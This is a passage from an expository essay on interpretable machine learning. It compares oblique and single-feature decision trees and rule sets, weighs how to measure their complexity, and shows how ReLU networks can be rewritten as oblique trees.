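OC1 then repeats the procedure on each side of the split. If a node has fewer than twice as many cases as there are features, OC1 tries only axis-parallel splits by default. With so few cases, a hyperplane can usually separate the classes even if the labels are random, so a good oblique split would be little evidence of a real pattern.

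The random steps matter a great deal. Murthy and colleagues made artificial data with ten features, in which the class depends on whether the first five add up to less than the last five, so a tree with one oblique condition and two leaves is enough. Without random steps, OC1 produced an average of 67 leaves and got 89.8% right. With 20 restarts and up to 20 random directions at a time, it got 97.2% right with about 14 leaves. It found the single hyperplane consistently only when they allowed 200 random directions. A tree with 14 leaves is still hard to read, because it has 13 conditions with up to ten features each, and the simple rule is difficult to see in them.

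Experiments on real data compared OC1 with a version limited to axis-parallel splits and with C4.5. The table shows averages over ten rounds of cross-validation.

| Data | Accuracy, OC1 | Accuracy, axis-parallel OC1 | Accuracy, C4.5 | Leaves, OC1 | Leaves, axis-parallel OC1 | Leaves, C4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars and galaxies, bright | 98.9% | 98.1% | 98.5% | 4.3 | 6.9 | 14.3 |
| Stars and galaxies, dim | 95.0% | 94.0% | 93.3% | 13.0 | 29.3 | 77.9 |
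| Breast cancer | 96.2% | 94.5% | 95.3% | 2.8 | 6.4 | 9.8 |
| Iris | 94.7% | 92.7% | 95.1% | 3.1 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| Boston housing | 82.4% | 81.8% | 83.2% | 6.9 | 8.6 | 28.2 |
| Diabetes | 74.4% | 73.8% | 71.4% | 5.4 | 11.4 | 56.3 |

OC1 was more accurate than its axis-parallel version on all six datasets, by 0.6 to 2 points, and had fewer leaves. The difference between OC1 and C4.5 is larger, but much of it does not come from oblique splits. On the diabetes data, for example, the axis-parallel version of OC1 had 45 fewer leaves than C4.5, and allowing oblique splits removed only six more.

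### Why every feature gets a weight

OC1's impurity measure depends only on how many cases of each class fall on each side of the split. A condition with fourteen weights therefore scores the same as one with two if both divide the cases identically, so leaving out a feature does not by itself improve the score.

Several steps of the search also push weights away from zero. Step 2 sets the new weight to the midpoint of a gap, which is almost never exactly zero. OC1 may also accept a change that leaves the impurity the same, so that the search doesn't get stuck, and this can give a weight to a feature that contributes nothing. Step 3 changes every weight at once, and step 4 starts from random weights.

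Programs that avoid this kind of search can have the same problem. *HHCART* (Wickramarachchi, Robertson and colleagues, 2015) finds the direction in which the cases of one class are most spread out. It reflects the data so that this direction lies along an axis, finds the best axis-parallel split in the reflected data, and reflects that split back. If applicants lie along a band where income rises by 2 for every 1 of debt, one of the reflected axes measures 2·debt − income, so a threshold on it gives a condition like the lender's. But with many features, the main direction of a class usually involves all of them, and then the reflected axes do too.

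*Hinge Regression Tree* (Li, Lin and Xu, 2026) builds trees that predict a number instead of a class. Each node fits two linear functions to its cases and takes the larger of the two values, or the smaller. The split is where the two functions are equal. The program alternates between assigning each case to one function and refitting both by least squares.

These trees can be both small and accurate. On data about the strength of concrete, Li and colleagues report a typical error of 6.92 with about six leaves. Published results for CART, a standard program for single-feature trees, show an error of 7.22 with 113 leaves. On CT scan data with 384 features, their tree had 93 leaves against CART's 700 and roughly half the error. But each of its 92 or so splits can give a weight to all 384 features. Nobody could read a tree with about 35,000 weights in its conditions and further linear functions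 in its leaves.

In the Delft University of Technology thesis *Thinking Outside the Box*, Ter Horst (2025) tested whether oblique trees help policy analysts. The analysts run a simulation thousands of times under different assumptions and look for simple descriptions of the runs in which a policy succeeds or fails. Ter Horst first tried six oblique tree programs on artificial shapes. With two features, a modified OC1 and two versions of HHCART captured over 90% of the target cases with trees three levels deep, versus about 80% for CART. With three features, they captured over 75%, versus about 55% for CART.

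The advantage disappeared on a model of the European Union's energy transition with 46 uncertain inputs. HHCART would have put all 46 into its splits, so ter Horst ranked the inputs by importance and gave the program only the top two, three, four or five. He judged that more than five would make the conditions too hard to interpret. Even so, the resulting descriptions were more fragmented and harder to understand than those of established methods, and they performed no better. The complicated conditions turned out to be effectively single-feature rules. Similarly, "income − 0.01·debt ≥ 40" is nearly the same policy as "income ≥ 40" for debts of up to 45, because the debt term changes the required income by at most 0.45.

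Ter Horst concludes that analysts should keep using the simpler methods. He limits this conclusion to programs that build the tree one split at a time without choosing a few features for each split. He recommends testing programs that do choose a few features for each split.

### Removing features from a split

The oldest way to shorten an oblique condition is to find a good split and then delete features from it. Breiman and colleagues did this in 1984 in CART-LC, the version of CART that allows weighted sums. It uses backward elimination, which repeatedly removes the least useful feature as long as the split gets only slightly worse.

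This works well when features carry much the same information, as this year's and last year's income did in an earlier example. From the condition 5·(this year's income) − 3·(last year's income) ≥ 60, the program could delete either year's income and adjust the other's weight with almost no effect on decisions. The shorter condition is easier to read, but it doesn't show that the deleted feature was irrelevant.

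It is hard to say how much deletion reduces accuracy in CART-LC, because Murthy and colleagues left this step out of the version they wrote for their experiments, and Wickramarachchi and colleagues also tested a version without it.

One can also select features before building the tree. When Murthy and colleagues did this for data from the Hubble Space Telescope, they reduced 20 features to 2, and the trees became simpler and more accurate. This isn't surprising, because useless features give the program more ways to fit accidents in the training data and make good splits harder to find. The drawback is that the whole tree is limited to those two features, even if a third would be useful at one node.

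### Penalising weights

A program can remove features while it learns, rather than afterwards, by penalising every nonzero weight. Fung and colleagues did this for a single hyperplane by penalising the sum of the absolute weights. Tree alternating optimisation, which Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali introduced in 2018, can do the same throughout a tree.

*An Experimental Comparison of Old and New Decision Tree Algorithms* (2019) describes a method that starts with a complete tree and improves one node at a time while the rest stays fixed. For each training case that reaches the node, the program compares the predictions from sending it left and right, then labels the case with the better direction. If both predictions are equally good, the program ignores the case. It then looks for a condition that sends each remaining case in its labeled direction, which is an ordinary two-class problem.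 Nodes at the same depth don't affect each other, so the program can improve them separately.

Since each node poses an ordinary classification problem, the program can add a penalty on the absolute weights. A simplified calculation shows why this removes features. Suppose the best value of a weight without a penalty is a, and the cost of moving it to w is ½(w − a)². Adding a penalty of λ·|w| moves the best weight towards zero by λ, and if it reaches zero, it stays there. A squared penalty of ½λw² only divides the weight by 1 + λ, so it never becomes exactly zero. With λ = 0.5, the two penalties have these effects:

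| Feature | No penalty | Absolute penalty | Squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.93 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Debt | −1.87 | −1.37 | −1.25 |
| Age | 0.46 | 0 | 0.31 |

The absolute penalty removes age from the condition, while the squared penalty keeps all three features. The Hinge Regression Tree offers only the squared penalty, which makes its fits more stable but doesn't shorten its conditions.

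The absolute penalty also distorts the weights that remain. It raises the amount of income that cancels 1 unit of debt from about 2 units to 3.2. Refitting the remaining weights without the penalty can correct this. A feature recorded in large numbers has a tiny weight, so the penalty has little effect on it. The features should therefore be on comparable scales before the penalty is applied.

Li and colleagues list published results for tree alternating optimisation with and without oblique conditions on seven datasets. The oblique trees had smaller errors on six of them. On four, however, they also had more leaves, such as 59 instead of 13 for predicting the age of abalone. Oblique conditions therefore don't guarantee a smaller tree. The comparison omits the number of zero weights, so we can't tell from it how readable the conditions were or how much worse the trees would have been with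 shorter ones.

### Two features at a time

A stricter approach allows at most two features in each condition. The main benefit is that a reader can see the condition on a graph. Without any arithmetic, an applicant can find their position on a graph of the lender's policy and read off the income they would need.

The limit also makes an exhaustive search possible. *CART-ELC* (Laack, 2025) considers the hyperplane through every set of r training cases, for every choice of r features. For the breast cancer data, two features at a time give about 8.4 million lines, and three give about 4.4 billion planes. Laack found the search too slow in most cases with three or more features, and even with two, it suits only small datasets.

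The next table compares CART-ELC with OC1. The last two columns give the maximum number of weights in a tree of average size, which is the number of nodes times the number of features allowed in each node.

| Data | Accuracy, OC1 | Accuracy, CART-ELC | Leaves, OC1 | Leaves, CART-ELC | Most weights, OC1 | Most weights, CART-ELC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars and galaxies, bright | 98.9% | 98.9% | 4.3 | 3.7 | 46 | 5 |
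| Stars and galaxies, dim | 95.0% | 95.2% | 13.0 | 9.8 | 168 | 18 |
| Breast cancer | 96.2% | 96.3% | 2.8 | 2.0 | 16 | 2 |
| Boston housing | 82.4% | 83.5% | 6.9 | 4.0 | 77 | 6 |
| Diabetes | 74.4% | 74.5% | 5.4 | 4.0 | 35 | 6 |

On these data, limiting conditions to two features did not reduce accuracy. For breast cancer, a single condition on two features was as accurate as OC1's larger trees with up to nine features per condition. The comparison somewhat favours CART-ELC, because Laack took OC1's figures from the 1994 paper but chose CART-ELC's depth and number of features using the same test scores he reports. Still, this seems unlikely to hide a large loss of accuracy.

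Each line in CART-ELC passes through at least two training cases. This leaves no gap between the boundary and the nearest cases, so similar new cases may fall on the wrong side. Laack thinks this is why HHCART did slightly better on the breast cancer data, with 96.9%.

Two features aren't always enough. In the artificial ten-feature data, all ten features matter equally, and the best condition on two of them, which compares one of the first five with one of the last five, gets only about 65% of cases right. A tree could combine many such conditions, but it would again be approximating the boundary with a staircase. *Convergence Rates of Oblique Regression Trees for Flexible Function Libraries* (Cattaneo, Chandak and Klusowski, 2023) gives a way to measure what a restricted search loses at a single node, based on how often its best split achieves at least a given fraction of the improvement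 from the best unrestricted split. Limiting the search to two features loses nothing for the lender's two-feature policy but loses a lot for the ten-feature data.

If a graph replaces the formula, the boundary doesn't have to be a straight line. Upadhya and Cohen (2025), in *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching*, let each node use a shape function, which can send any set of values left and the rest right. With one feature, a node could send body temperatures below 36 °C and above 38 °C to the same branch, which would take an ordinary tree two splits. With two features, a small inner tree divides the graph into regions, and the program assigns each region to a branch to separate the classes as well as possible, which gives the reader a two-colour map of the split.

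Upadhya and Cohen compared these trees on 23 datasets with BiCART, which uses straight lines on two features. With two levels, the trees using maps had an average accuracy of 89.3%, compared with 87.3% for BiCART. BiCART needed six levels to reach 89.6%. Tree alternating optimisation improved both kinds of tree by less than one point. The maps thus allow much shallower trees, but each map can be more complicated than a line. Upadhya and Cohen acknowledge that shape functions may take more effort to understand than simple thresholds, and they recommend testing this with people.

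Graphs also don't help readers picture the whole region a rule covers. If one condition combines income and debt, another income and age, and a third debt and age, each can be graphed clearly, but together they define a three-dimensional region that none of the graphs shows.

### Whole-number weights

A condition with many features can be easy to read if its weights are simple, as in "at least 5 of 10". A risk score uses the same idea by assigning each feature a small whole number of points, which the reader adds up.

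Rounding a weight to a simpler number sometimes changes no decisions. For the four applicants in the OC1 example, the program could have used 2 instead of 1.96 with the same results. With more applicants, the gaps between them narrow, and rounding starts to change decisions near the boundary. If debts are spread evenly from 0 to 45 and incomes from 10 to 100, changing the weight from 1.96 to 2 changes the decision for 1% of applicants.

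The heart disease rule from NeuroLinear shows what a points version might look like. Most of its weights happen to be close to multiples of 35:

| Patient's characteristics | Original weight | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 36 | 1 |
| Chest pain is not angina | 71 | 2 |
| Chest pain is typical angina | 138 | 4 |
| ST segment slopes upwards | 66 | 2 |
| No major vessels coloured | 100 | 3 |
| Exercise brings on angina | −48 | −1 |

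The patient is negative if blood pressure plus 22 times the ST depression is at most 54 + 35·points. The man in the earlier example has 4 points, so his limit is 194. His measurements come to about 176, so he is still negative. The least accurate conversion is for exercise angina, which now lowers the limit by 35 instead of 48. As a result, some patients with exercise angina who were just above the limit would change from positive to negative, which is the more dangerous kind of mistake.

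Rounding each weight separately may not give the best points, because an error in one weight can sometimes offset an error in another. In their 2019 work on risk scores, Ustun and Rudin therefore search for the best whole numbers directly, which is harder to compute than fitting ordinary weights. Such restrictions can also make some groups impossible to separate exactly, as with the polyhedra for describing clusters.

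### Features in the same unit

None of these methods stops a program from adding years to money. A simple way to prevent this is to group the features by unit before learning and allow weighted sums only within a group. The lender's program could then combine income with debt, but age would need its own condition.

This excludes some policies, but a program can approximate them. The lender's three-feature policy was income − 2·debt + 0.5·age ≥ 30. With applicants aged 20 to 60 and four age bands, it becomes four rules:

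| Age | Approve if income − 2·debt is at least |
|---|---|
| 20 to 30 | 17.5 |
| 30 to 40 | 12.5 |
| 40 to 50 | 7.5 |
| 50 to 60 | 2.5 |

The score is now always an amount of money, and no applicant's required income differs from the original policy's by more than 2,500. But there are four rules instead of one, and the required income drops by 5,000 on certain birthdays. With several features in other units, the number of bands would multiply.

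A shared unit is also an imperfect test of whether a sum makes sense. It would rule out body-mass index but allow the misleading "5·(this year's income) − 3·(last year's income)".

### Short sums without a meaning

A condition can be short and have simple weights but still mean nothing to its reader. Gudys and Sikora's condition for the balance scale, "0.75·(right distance) − 0.5·(left weight) ≥ 1", has only two features. Multiplying it by 4 gives whole-number weights of 3 and −2, which makes it easier to compute but no easier to interpret.

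The points in the heart disease rule are also easy to add up, but typical angina counts towards a prediction of no heart disease.

A person has to judge whether a sum is meaningful by recognising it as a quantity they could use for other purposes, as a loan officer might with "income less twice the debt". The programs can't check this because they only measure which cases fall on each side of the boundary. Laack judges interpretability by the number of features and the size of the tree, which would both be the same for the lender's policy and "income − 2·age ≥ 10".

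## Is a small model with oblique conditions simpler than a larger one without them?

Laack measures features per condition and tree size, which can rank two models differently when one has a few long conditions and the other has many short ones. Deciding which is simpler requires a single scale that covers both measures. Behzadimanesh and colleagues use such a scale to compare their method, sparse oblique rule boosting, with four others. Their models are usually simpler on this scale, but the result depends on how much complexity the scale assigns to a weighted sum.

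### How the rules add up

These models add up the numbers attached to the rules that apply to a case, including a default rule that always applies. For a yes/no question, the formula 1/(1 + e^(−total)) turns the total into a probability.

In the Iris model, the default is −4.54 and the only other rule adds 6.84. A flower that satisfies the rule has a total of 2.30, which gives a 91% probability of being Versicolor. Any other flower has a probability of 1%.

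The single-feature model for the same task has a default of 0.06 and four rules. Suppose a flower has petals 4.5 cm long and 1.4 cm wide, and sepals 2.8 cm wide. Only one of the four rules applies, and it adds 2.39, so the probability is 92%. Both models classify this flower the same way, but the single-feature model has eight conditions to check, while the oblique model has three.

### Learning a condition

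Boosting adds rules one at a time, each meant to correct the errors of the model so far. Suppose the lender has records of 100 applicants and approved 80 of them. With only a default rule, the model gives everyone an 80% probability of approval. The program then calculates each applicant's gradient, which is the predicted probability minus the actual outcome (1 for approved, 0 for refused). It is −0.2 for each approved applicant and 0.8 for each refused one. The gradient is negative when the prediction is too low and positive when it is too high, and its absolute value is the size of the error.

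A rule adds the same number to every applicant it covers, so it works best if their gradients have the same sign. The program therefore searches for a condition that covers applicants whose gradients have a sum as far from zero as possible. For a condition that covers 15 refused applicants and 10 approved ones, the sum is 15·0.8 − 10·0.2 = 10.

The highest possible total is 16, from covering all 20 refused applicants and nobody else. The condition above loses 4 for the five refused applicants it misses and 2 for the ten approved ones it covers. Finding a condition with a high total is therefore an ordinary classification problem in which some mistakes count more than others. The program can treat the sign of each applicant's gradient as the class to predict and its size as the importance of classifying that applicant correctly. It also repeats the search with the signs reversed, to find conditions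 that mostly cover approved applicants.

Finding the hyperplane with the fewest weighted mistakes is still too hard in general, so the program uses logistic regression, which replaces the count of mistakes with a smooth function that a computer can minimise quickly. It adds a penalty on the absolute weights, as some tree programs do, but it fixes the number of features rather than the strength of the penalty. It adjusts the strength until exactly that many weights are non-zero, which takes fewer than 20 attempts on average, and then refits those weights without the penalty.

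In the experiments, a rule could have at most five non-zero weights. The program builds a rule one weight at a time, either by adding a feature to an existing condition and refitting it, or by starting a new single-feature condition. This produces five candidates, with one to five weights, and the program keeps the one that predicts best on cases it set aside. Nothing in OC1 favors leaving a feature out, but this program keeps a longer sum only if it predicts the set-aside cases better than a shorter one. The program then recalculates the numbers of all the rules and looks for the next rule.

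### What the score counts

The complexity score is

number of rules + number of conditions + number of non-zero weights.

The score is the number of rules, conditions and weights added together, not counting the default rule. The simplest possible rule has one single-feature condition and scores 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. A rule with one condition on three features, such as "income − 2·debt + 0.5·age ≥ 30", scores 1 + 1 + 3 = 5. A rule with two single-feature conditions, such as "income ≥ 40 and debt ≤ 15", scores 1 + 2 + 2 = 5, so the two are equally complex by this measure.

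Researchers who work with single-feature rules often use size in a similar way. In *Better Short than Greedy*, Boley, Teshuva and colleagues (2021) treat the size of a rule set as a measure of its comprehensibility. In *Orthogonal Gradient Boosting for Simpler Additive Rule Ensembles*, Yang, Le Bodic and colleagues (2024) say that a rule set is interpretable only if the number and size of its rules are limited. Size is a reasonable shortcut when all the conditions are of the same kind, but less so when only some of them require arithmetic.

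Behzadimanesh and colleagues warn that the score mostly reflects storage, not mental effort. They suggest that different penalties for rules, conditions and weights could reflect that effort better, and that their method could use them, but they leave the choice of penalties to later research.

The score also favours oblique models because every single-feature rule set is a special case of an oblique one and has the same score either way. The simplest oblique model that reaches a given accuracy therefore can't score worse than the simplest single-feature model that reaches it. If a single-feature method finds a model with a better score at the same accuracy, the oblique method's search must have missed that model.

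### The results on 14 datasets

The comparison covers 14 datasets with mostly numerical features, and five methods:

- sparse oblique rule boosting
- boosting with single-feature conditions, using the program of Yang and colleagues
- RuleFit with oblique trees, which builds 40 trees and keeps a few of their rules
- neural rule ensembles, whose "rules" output a varying amount instead of a fixed number
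- explainable boosting machines, which add up a step-shaped graph for each feature and a few for pairs of features

Behzadimanesh and colleagues ran each method 15 times on each dataset, training it on up to 3,000 randomly drawn cases and testing it on the rest. They compared each model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, with that of a default rule alone. They recorded the lowest complexity, up to a limit of 100, at which each method cut the loss by 25%, 50% and 75%. The table shows median complexities for the two boosting methods on some of the datasets. A dash means that most runs did not reach the target.

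| Data | 25% cut, oblique | 25% cut, single-feature | 75% cut, oblique | 75% cut, single-feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknote | 5 | 3 | 5 | 35 |
| Voice | 7 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| Iris | 9 | 8 | 32 | 89 |
| Breast cancer | 6 | 7 | 9 | – |
| Friedman2 (artificial) | 7 | 5 | 16 | 13 |
| Adult | 7 | 28 | – | – |
| Red wine | 12 | 38 | – | – |
| Housing prices | 7 | 5 | – | – |

For a 25% cut, the oblique method had the lowest complexity of the five methods on seven datasets, and single-feature boosting had the lowest on five, counting ties. For a 50% cut, the oblique method had the lowest on five datasets and single-feature boosting on two. For a 75% cut, the counts were six and one, excluding Friedman3, an artificial dataset on which only the oblique method reached the target in most runs, with a median complexity of 84. On six datasets, no method typically achieved a 75% cut.

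The oblique method's advantage therefore grows with the accuracy required, as expected from the staircase calculation. A single threshold is enough for a rough prediction on the Banknote data, but following a slanted boundary closely takes many more. The oblique method has a median of 5 on these data at all three targets, so its first rule already met the hardest target.

This also explains why it loses at the easiest target. The program keeps the candidate that predicts best, even if a simpler one would meet the target, and it makes a model smaller only by using fewer rules. On the Voice data, its smallest model typically scored 7, although a rule with a score of 3 would have met the easiest target. The single-feature wins therefore reflect how the program searches more than which kind of condition is better.

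The choice of target can change the comparison considerably. In an earlier version of the work, *Interpretable Representation Learning for Additive Rule Ensembles*, Behzadimanesh, Le Bodic and colleagues (2025) set each target at the average loss of single-feature boosting across models of different sizes. With that target, the oblique method had the lowest complexity on all ten datasets, including Voice, where it scored 6 against 17.

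### Charging more for a sum

Suppose each weight in a sum of two or more features counts as c towards a model's complexity, while rules, conditions and the single weights in ordinary conditions still count as 1. How large would c have to be before the oblique models stopped being simpler?

The 2025 paper prints two small rule sets for the Banknote data, trained on just two measurements of an image, its variance and its skewness. The oblique model has one rule besides the default:

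2.81·variance + 1.5·skewness ≥ −0.28.

The oblique model scores 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. The single-feature model has two rules with four conditions in total, so it scores 2 + 4 + 4 = 10. If each weight in a sum counts as c instead of 1, the oblique model scores 2 + 2c, which equals 10 when c is 4. The single-feature model is simpler when c is greater than 4.

The 2026 paper prints rule sets for Iris and for Californian house prices, chosen as the smallest that halve the loss. On Iris, the oblique model remains simpler until the penalty c for each feature in a sum reaches 7, because only one of its three conditions is a sum. In the housing model, all ten weights belong to sums, so the ranking reverses at only 2.8. The margins in the main results vary just as widely. For a 75% cut in loss on the full Banknote data, the oblique model's score of 5 probably means one condition on three features. With the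 penalty, that score becomes 2 + 3c, which doesn't reach the single-feature model's 35 until c is 11. For a 25% cut on Friedman3, the scores are 5 and 7, and a penalty of 1.7 is enough to reverse the ranking.

Estimates from psychology give a rough idea of how much an oblique condition should realistically count towards a model's complexity. Bettman, Johnson and Payne (1988), in *A Componential Analysis of Cognitive Effort in Choice*, had seven adults choose between job candidates by following prescribed strategies. A computer revealed one number at a time and recorded how long each choice took. From these times, the researchers estimated that reading a number takes 1.19 seconds, multiplying 2.23, adding 0.84 and comparing 0.09.

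An ordinary condition requires reading a value and a threshold and comparing them, which comes to about 2.5 seconds. A condition with two weighted features takes about 11.3 seconds, because it requires five readings, two multiplications, an addition and a comparison. If an ordinary condition costs 2 points, as it does in the score, each weight in the sum should cost about 4. These are the estimated times for checking every condition in the printed models:

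| Data | Score, oblique | Score, single-feature | Charge at which the ranking flips | Seconds, oblique | Seconds, single-feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banknote, two features | 4 | 10 | 4 | 11 | 10 |
| Iris | 8 | 20 | 7 | 13 | 20 |
| Housing prices | 15 | 33 | 2.8 | 46 | 35 |

The oblique model remains simpler for Iris, the two models are about equally simple for Banknote, and the single-feature model is simpler for housing. Dividing the Banknote condition by 1.5 gives skewness a weight of 1, which removes one multiplication and cuts the time to about 8 seconds without changing any predictions.

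These times are only a rough guide. The participants mostly multiplied single digits, so multiplying a longitude by 0.98 would take much longer. A reader can also abandon an ordinary rule as soon as one condition fails. Both points favour the single-feature models. But the estimate for comparisons is very uncertain, because participants nearly always made them together with another step, discarding an option. If a comparison took one second, the two housing models would take about equally long.

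The complexity assigned to an oblique condition could also be based on operations instead of time. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) counts the operations needed to run a model, and 717 of its 930 participants ran a decision tree correctly, compared with 592 for a logistic regression. Still, counting an oblique condition as 1 seems too low, and counting it as 4 reverses some of the comparisons but not all.

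A higher complexity penalty for oblique conditions wouldn't be a reason to ban them. Behzadimanesh and colleagues' program chose its sums without any extra penalty for arithmetic. If the program applied the penalty while learning, it would use a sum only where it replaced enough ordinary conditions to outweigh the penalty.

The score can also overstate a model's complexity. For the housing data, RuleFit produced five oblique rules that score 32 because they contain 22 weights. But three of the rules use almost exactly the same sum of four features, and the other two share a sum of five, so a reader needs to work out only two sums. Counting each sum once reduces the score to 19.

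### When a combination already has a name

No charge for arithmetic can reflect whether the result means anything. In Behzadimanesh and colleagues' diabetes example, the weighted sum is the logarithm of body-mass index. The condition

log weight − 2·log height ≥ 3.4

means that body-mass index is at least 30, since the natural logarithm of 30 is about 3.4. Someone who is 1.70 m tall and weighs 87 kg just meets it. Nobody would want to check this condition in its logarithmic form, but a doctor can replace it with "body-mass index ≥ 30" and read it as a single-feature condition.

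Body-mass index can replace the oblique condition even if the learned coefficients are slightly off. If the coefficient for log height were −1.84 instead of −2, and the threshold gave the same weight limit for people 1.70 m tall, the two weight limits would differ by less than 2 kg for heights between 1.50 m and 1.90 m. A developer could then add body-mass index as a feature, retrain the model and drop the oblique condition if the new model predicts as well.

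Behzadimanesh and colleagues say that their method reduces the need to construct features by hand. In this example, the program can find the combination, but someone still had to decide to take logarithms, and someone has to recognise what the combination is.

The housing model is a harder case. One of its rules applies if

0.52·income + 0.01·house age + 0.27·bedrooms − latitude − 0.98·longitude ≥ 84.02,

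where income is the median for the area and bedrooms is the average per home. Longitudes in California are negative, so the last two terms add up to a larger number the further southwest a place is. On a map, places with equal totals for these two terms lie on a line from northwest to southeast, roughly parallel to much of the coast. Single-feature rules have to use rectangles instead, such as everything north and east of a point near Oakland.

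The location terms come to 82.2 for San Francisco and 80.7 for Fresno, which is inland. To make up the difference, an area in Fresno needs a median income about 3 points higher than one in San Francisco. That is more than the gap between the single-feature model's lowest and highest income thresholds, 2.35 and 5.11. RuleFit's oblique rules give latitude and longitude nearly the same relative weights, so the direction probably didn't arise by chance from one program's search.

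Calling this combination "closeness to the coast" would mislead readers about Eureka, which is on the coast in the far north but scores 80.9, closer to Fresno's score than to San Francisco's. That score may suit the prices. The name also covers only two of the five terms. In the full condition, income, the age of the houses and the number of bedrooms can offset location, and that total has no familiar name.

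A reader can't always tell from the printed rule whether a particular area meets the threshold, because the weights are rounded. Longitudes are around −120, so rounding their weight to two decimals can change the sum by 0.6, more than a one-point change in income would. Rounding hardly affects comparisons between towns, because it changes all their totals by nearly the same amount.

A familiar combination makes a condition easier to read only if its name describes the whole sum and the learned weights are close to those in the usual definition. It also helps if the reader knows its typical values. Body-mass index meets these criteria for a doctor. The Iris condition, which compares petal length with sepal width, has no common name, but both are lengths that a reader can picture side by side. The Banknote condition adds the variance of an image to its skewness, and most readers would not know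 what that sum measures, even though its model has the lowest score of the three printed oblique models.

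## What happens when the rules describe a neural network?

A neural network consists largely of weighted sums like the one in the Banknote rule. In a common design, each unit is a rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs max(0, w·x + b), where w·x is a weighted sum of its inputs and b is a constant called the bias. The unit is off, with output 0, on one side of the hyperplane w·x = −b. On the other side it is on, and its output rises in proportion to the distance from the hyperplane. NeuroLinear's units had S-shaped activation functions, so it had to group their activations into intervals before writing rules. Oblique rules can describe a ReLU network exactly because the function it computes is made up of linear pieces.

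### Seven regions by hand

Suppose the lender replaces its policy with a network that has two inputs, income and debt in thousands, and three hidden units:

- unit 1 = max(0, income − 2·debt − 10)
- unit 2 = max(0, income + debt − 70)
- unit 3 = max(0, 3·debt − income − 30)

The score is unit 1 + unit 2 − unit 3, and the lender approves anyone who scores at least 10.

For an applicant who earns 60 and owes 15, the three weighted sums come to 20, 5 and −45. Units 1 and 2 are on, unit 3 is off, and the score is 25. Everyone with the same on/off pattern satisfies three conditions:

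- income − 2·debt > 10
- income + debt > 70
- 3·debt − income ≤ 30

For all these applicants, the score is (income − 2·debt − 10) + (income + debt − 70), which simplifies to 2·income − debt − 80. The three conditions enclose a convex polyhedron, called a linear region because the network computes a single linear function inside it. Adding a fourth condition, 2·income − debt ≥ 90, turns them into an oblique rule for approval.

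Three units have eight possible on/off patterns, but three lines divide the plane into only seven regions. The missing pattern has units 1 and 3 on and unit 2 off. If units 1 and 3 are both on, debt must be above 40 and income above 90, which turns unit 2 on as well.

| Units that are on | Score | Approve if |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Never |
| 1 | income − 2·debt − 10 | income − 2·debt ≥ 20 |
| 2 | income + debt − 70 | income + debt ≥ 80 |
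| 3 | income − 3·debt + 30 | Never |
| 1 and 2 | 2·income − debt − 80 | 2·income − debt ≥ 90 |
| 2 and 3 | 2·income − 2·debt − 40 | income − debt ≥ 25 |
| All | 3·income − 4·debt − 50 | Always |

Fitting these pieces together gives the income that an applicant needs at each level of debt:

| Debt | Required income |
|---|---|
| Up to 16.7 | 20 + 2·debt |
| 16.7 to 23.3 | 45 + 0.5·debt |
| 23.3 to 27.5 | 80 − debt |
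| Above 27.5 | 25 + debt |

In the third row, the required income falls as debt rises, which is odd. Someone who owes 23 needs an income of 56.5, but someone who owes 27 needs only 53. The cause is unit 2, which counts debt in the applicant's favour. When unit 1 or unit 3 is also on, it outweighs this effect. A reader who looked at the three formulas separately could easily miss the problem.

### Counting a network's regions

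Most networks have several layers of units, each taking the previous layer's outputs as inputs. Within one region of the first layer, that layer's outputs are linear functions of the features, so a second-layer unit divides the region with a hyperplane. The linear functions are different in the neighbouring region, so the second-layer unit's boundary bends where it crosses the border.

Layers can multiply the number of regions. Take a single feature x between 0 and 1 and the function

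2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − ½),

which rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0. It uses two units and has two straight pieces. Feeding its output into the same function again gives four pieces, because the second copy goes up and down once while the first rises and once more while it falls. Ten copies in a row use 20 units and produce 1,024 pieces. Twenty units in a single layer can produce at most 21.

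Montúfar and colleagues extended this folding argument to several features in 2014. By their formula, some networks with two features and three layers of ten units have at least 35,000 regions. A network with all 30 units in one layer has at most 466, by the region-counting formula for hyperplanes.

However, those 35,000 regions require carefully chosen weights. Hanin and Rolnick found in 2019 that networks with random starting weights have far fewer regions, and that training does not change the number much. They estimate roughly Nᵈ/d! regions for N units and d features, regardless of how the units are arranged in layers. For 30 units and two features this is 450, about the same as for a single layer.

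Even without the extra regions from folding, a single layer of 100 units with 20 features can have about 7 × 10²⁰ regions. Most will contain no real cases, since 10,000 applicants can occupy at most 10,000 regions. But to know how the network would treat a new applicant, a reader may need the rule for a region that no earlier applicant was in.

### Rewriting the network as a tree

An oblique tree can reproduce the lender's network exactly. The root tests whether unit 1 is on, the next level tests unit 2, and the third level tests unit 3. Each leaf holds the linear function for its on/off pattern. After removing the leaf that no applicant can reach and the unnecessary test above it, the tree has six tests and seven leaves.

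The method also works for later layers. Along any path, the earlier tests determine which units are on, so the inputs to the next layer are known linear functions of the original features. A program can substitute these functions into the next layer's tests to obtain oblique conditions on the original features.

*Neural Networks are Decision Trees* (Aytekin, 2022) applies this to any network with piecewise linear units, including the convolutional networks used for images. It concludes that neural networks are "interpretable by design" and that the idea of a black box is obsolete. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) formally proves the equivalence. *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) proves it for networks with one output unit and checks a small example, where the network and the tree both output 3.5.

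The equivalence is correct, but the conclusion about interpretability doesn't follow from it. To produce decisions instead of scores, the lender's tree needs another test in four of its seven leaves, making ten in total. The table of required incomes describes the same policy with three thresholds on debt and four oblique conditions. The exact tree is longer because it tests every place where a unit switches on or off, even where the decision is the same on both sides.

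With more units, the tree becomes too large to print, because a network with n hidden units can need up to 2ⁿ leaves. Aytekin acknowledges that 64 units in the first layer are too many, since 2⁶⁴ is about 18 billion billion. Removing unreachable leaves and redundant tests helps in small cases, and it reduced one of his example trees from 16 leaves to 5. But each path can still contain one test per hidden unit, so following a single case through the tree takes roughly as much arithmetic as running the network. The conversion therefore gains little by Lipton's standard, which is that a person can go through every calculation in reasonable time.

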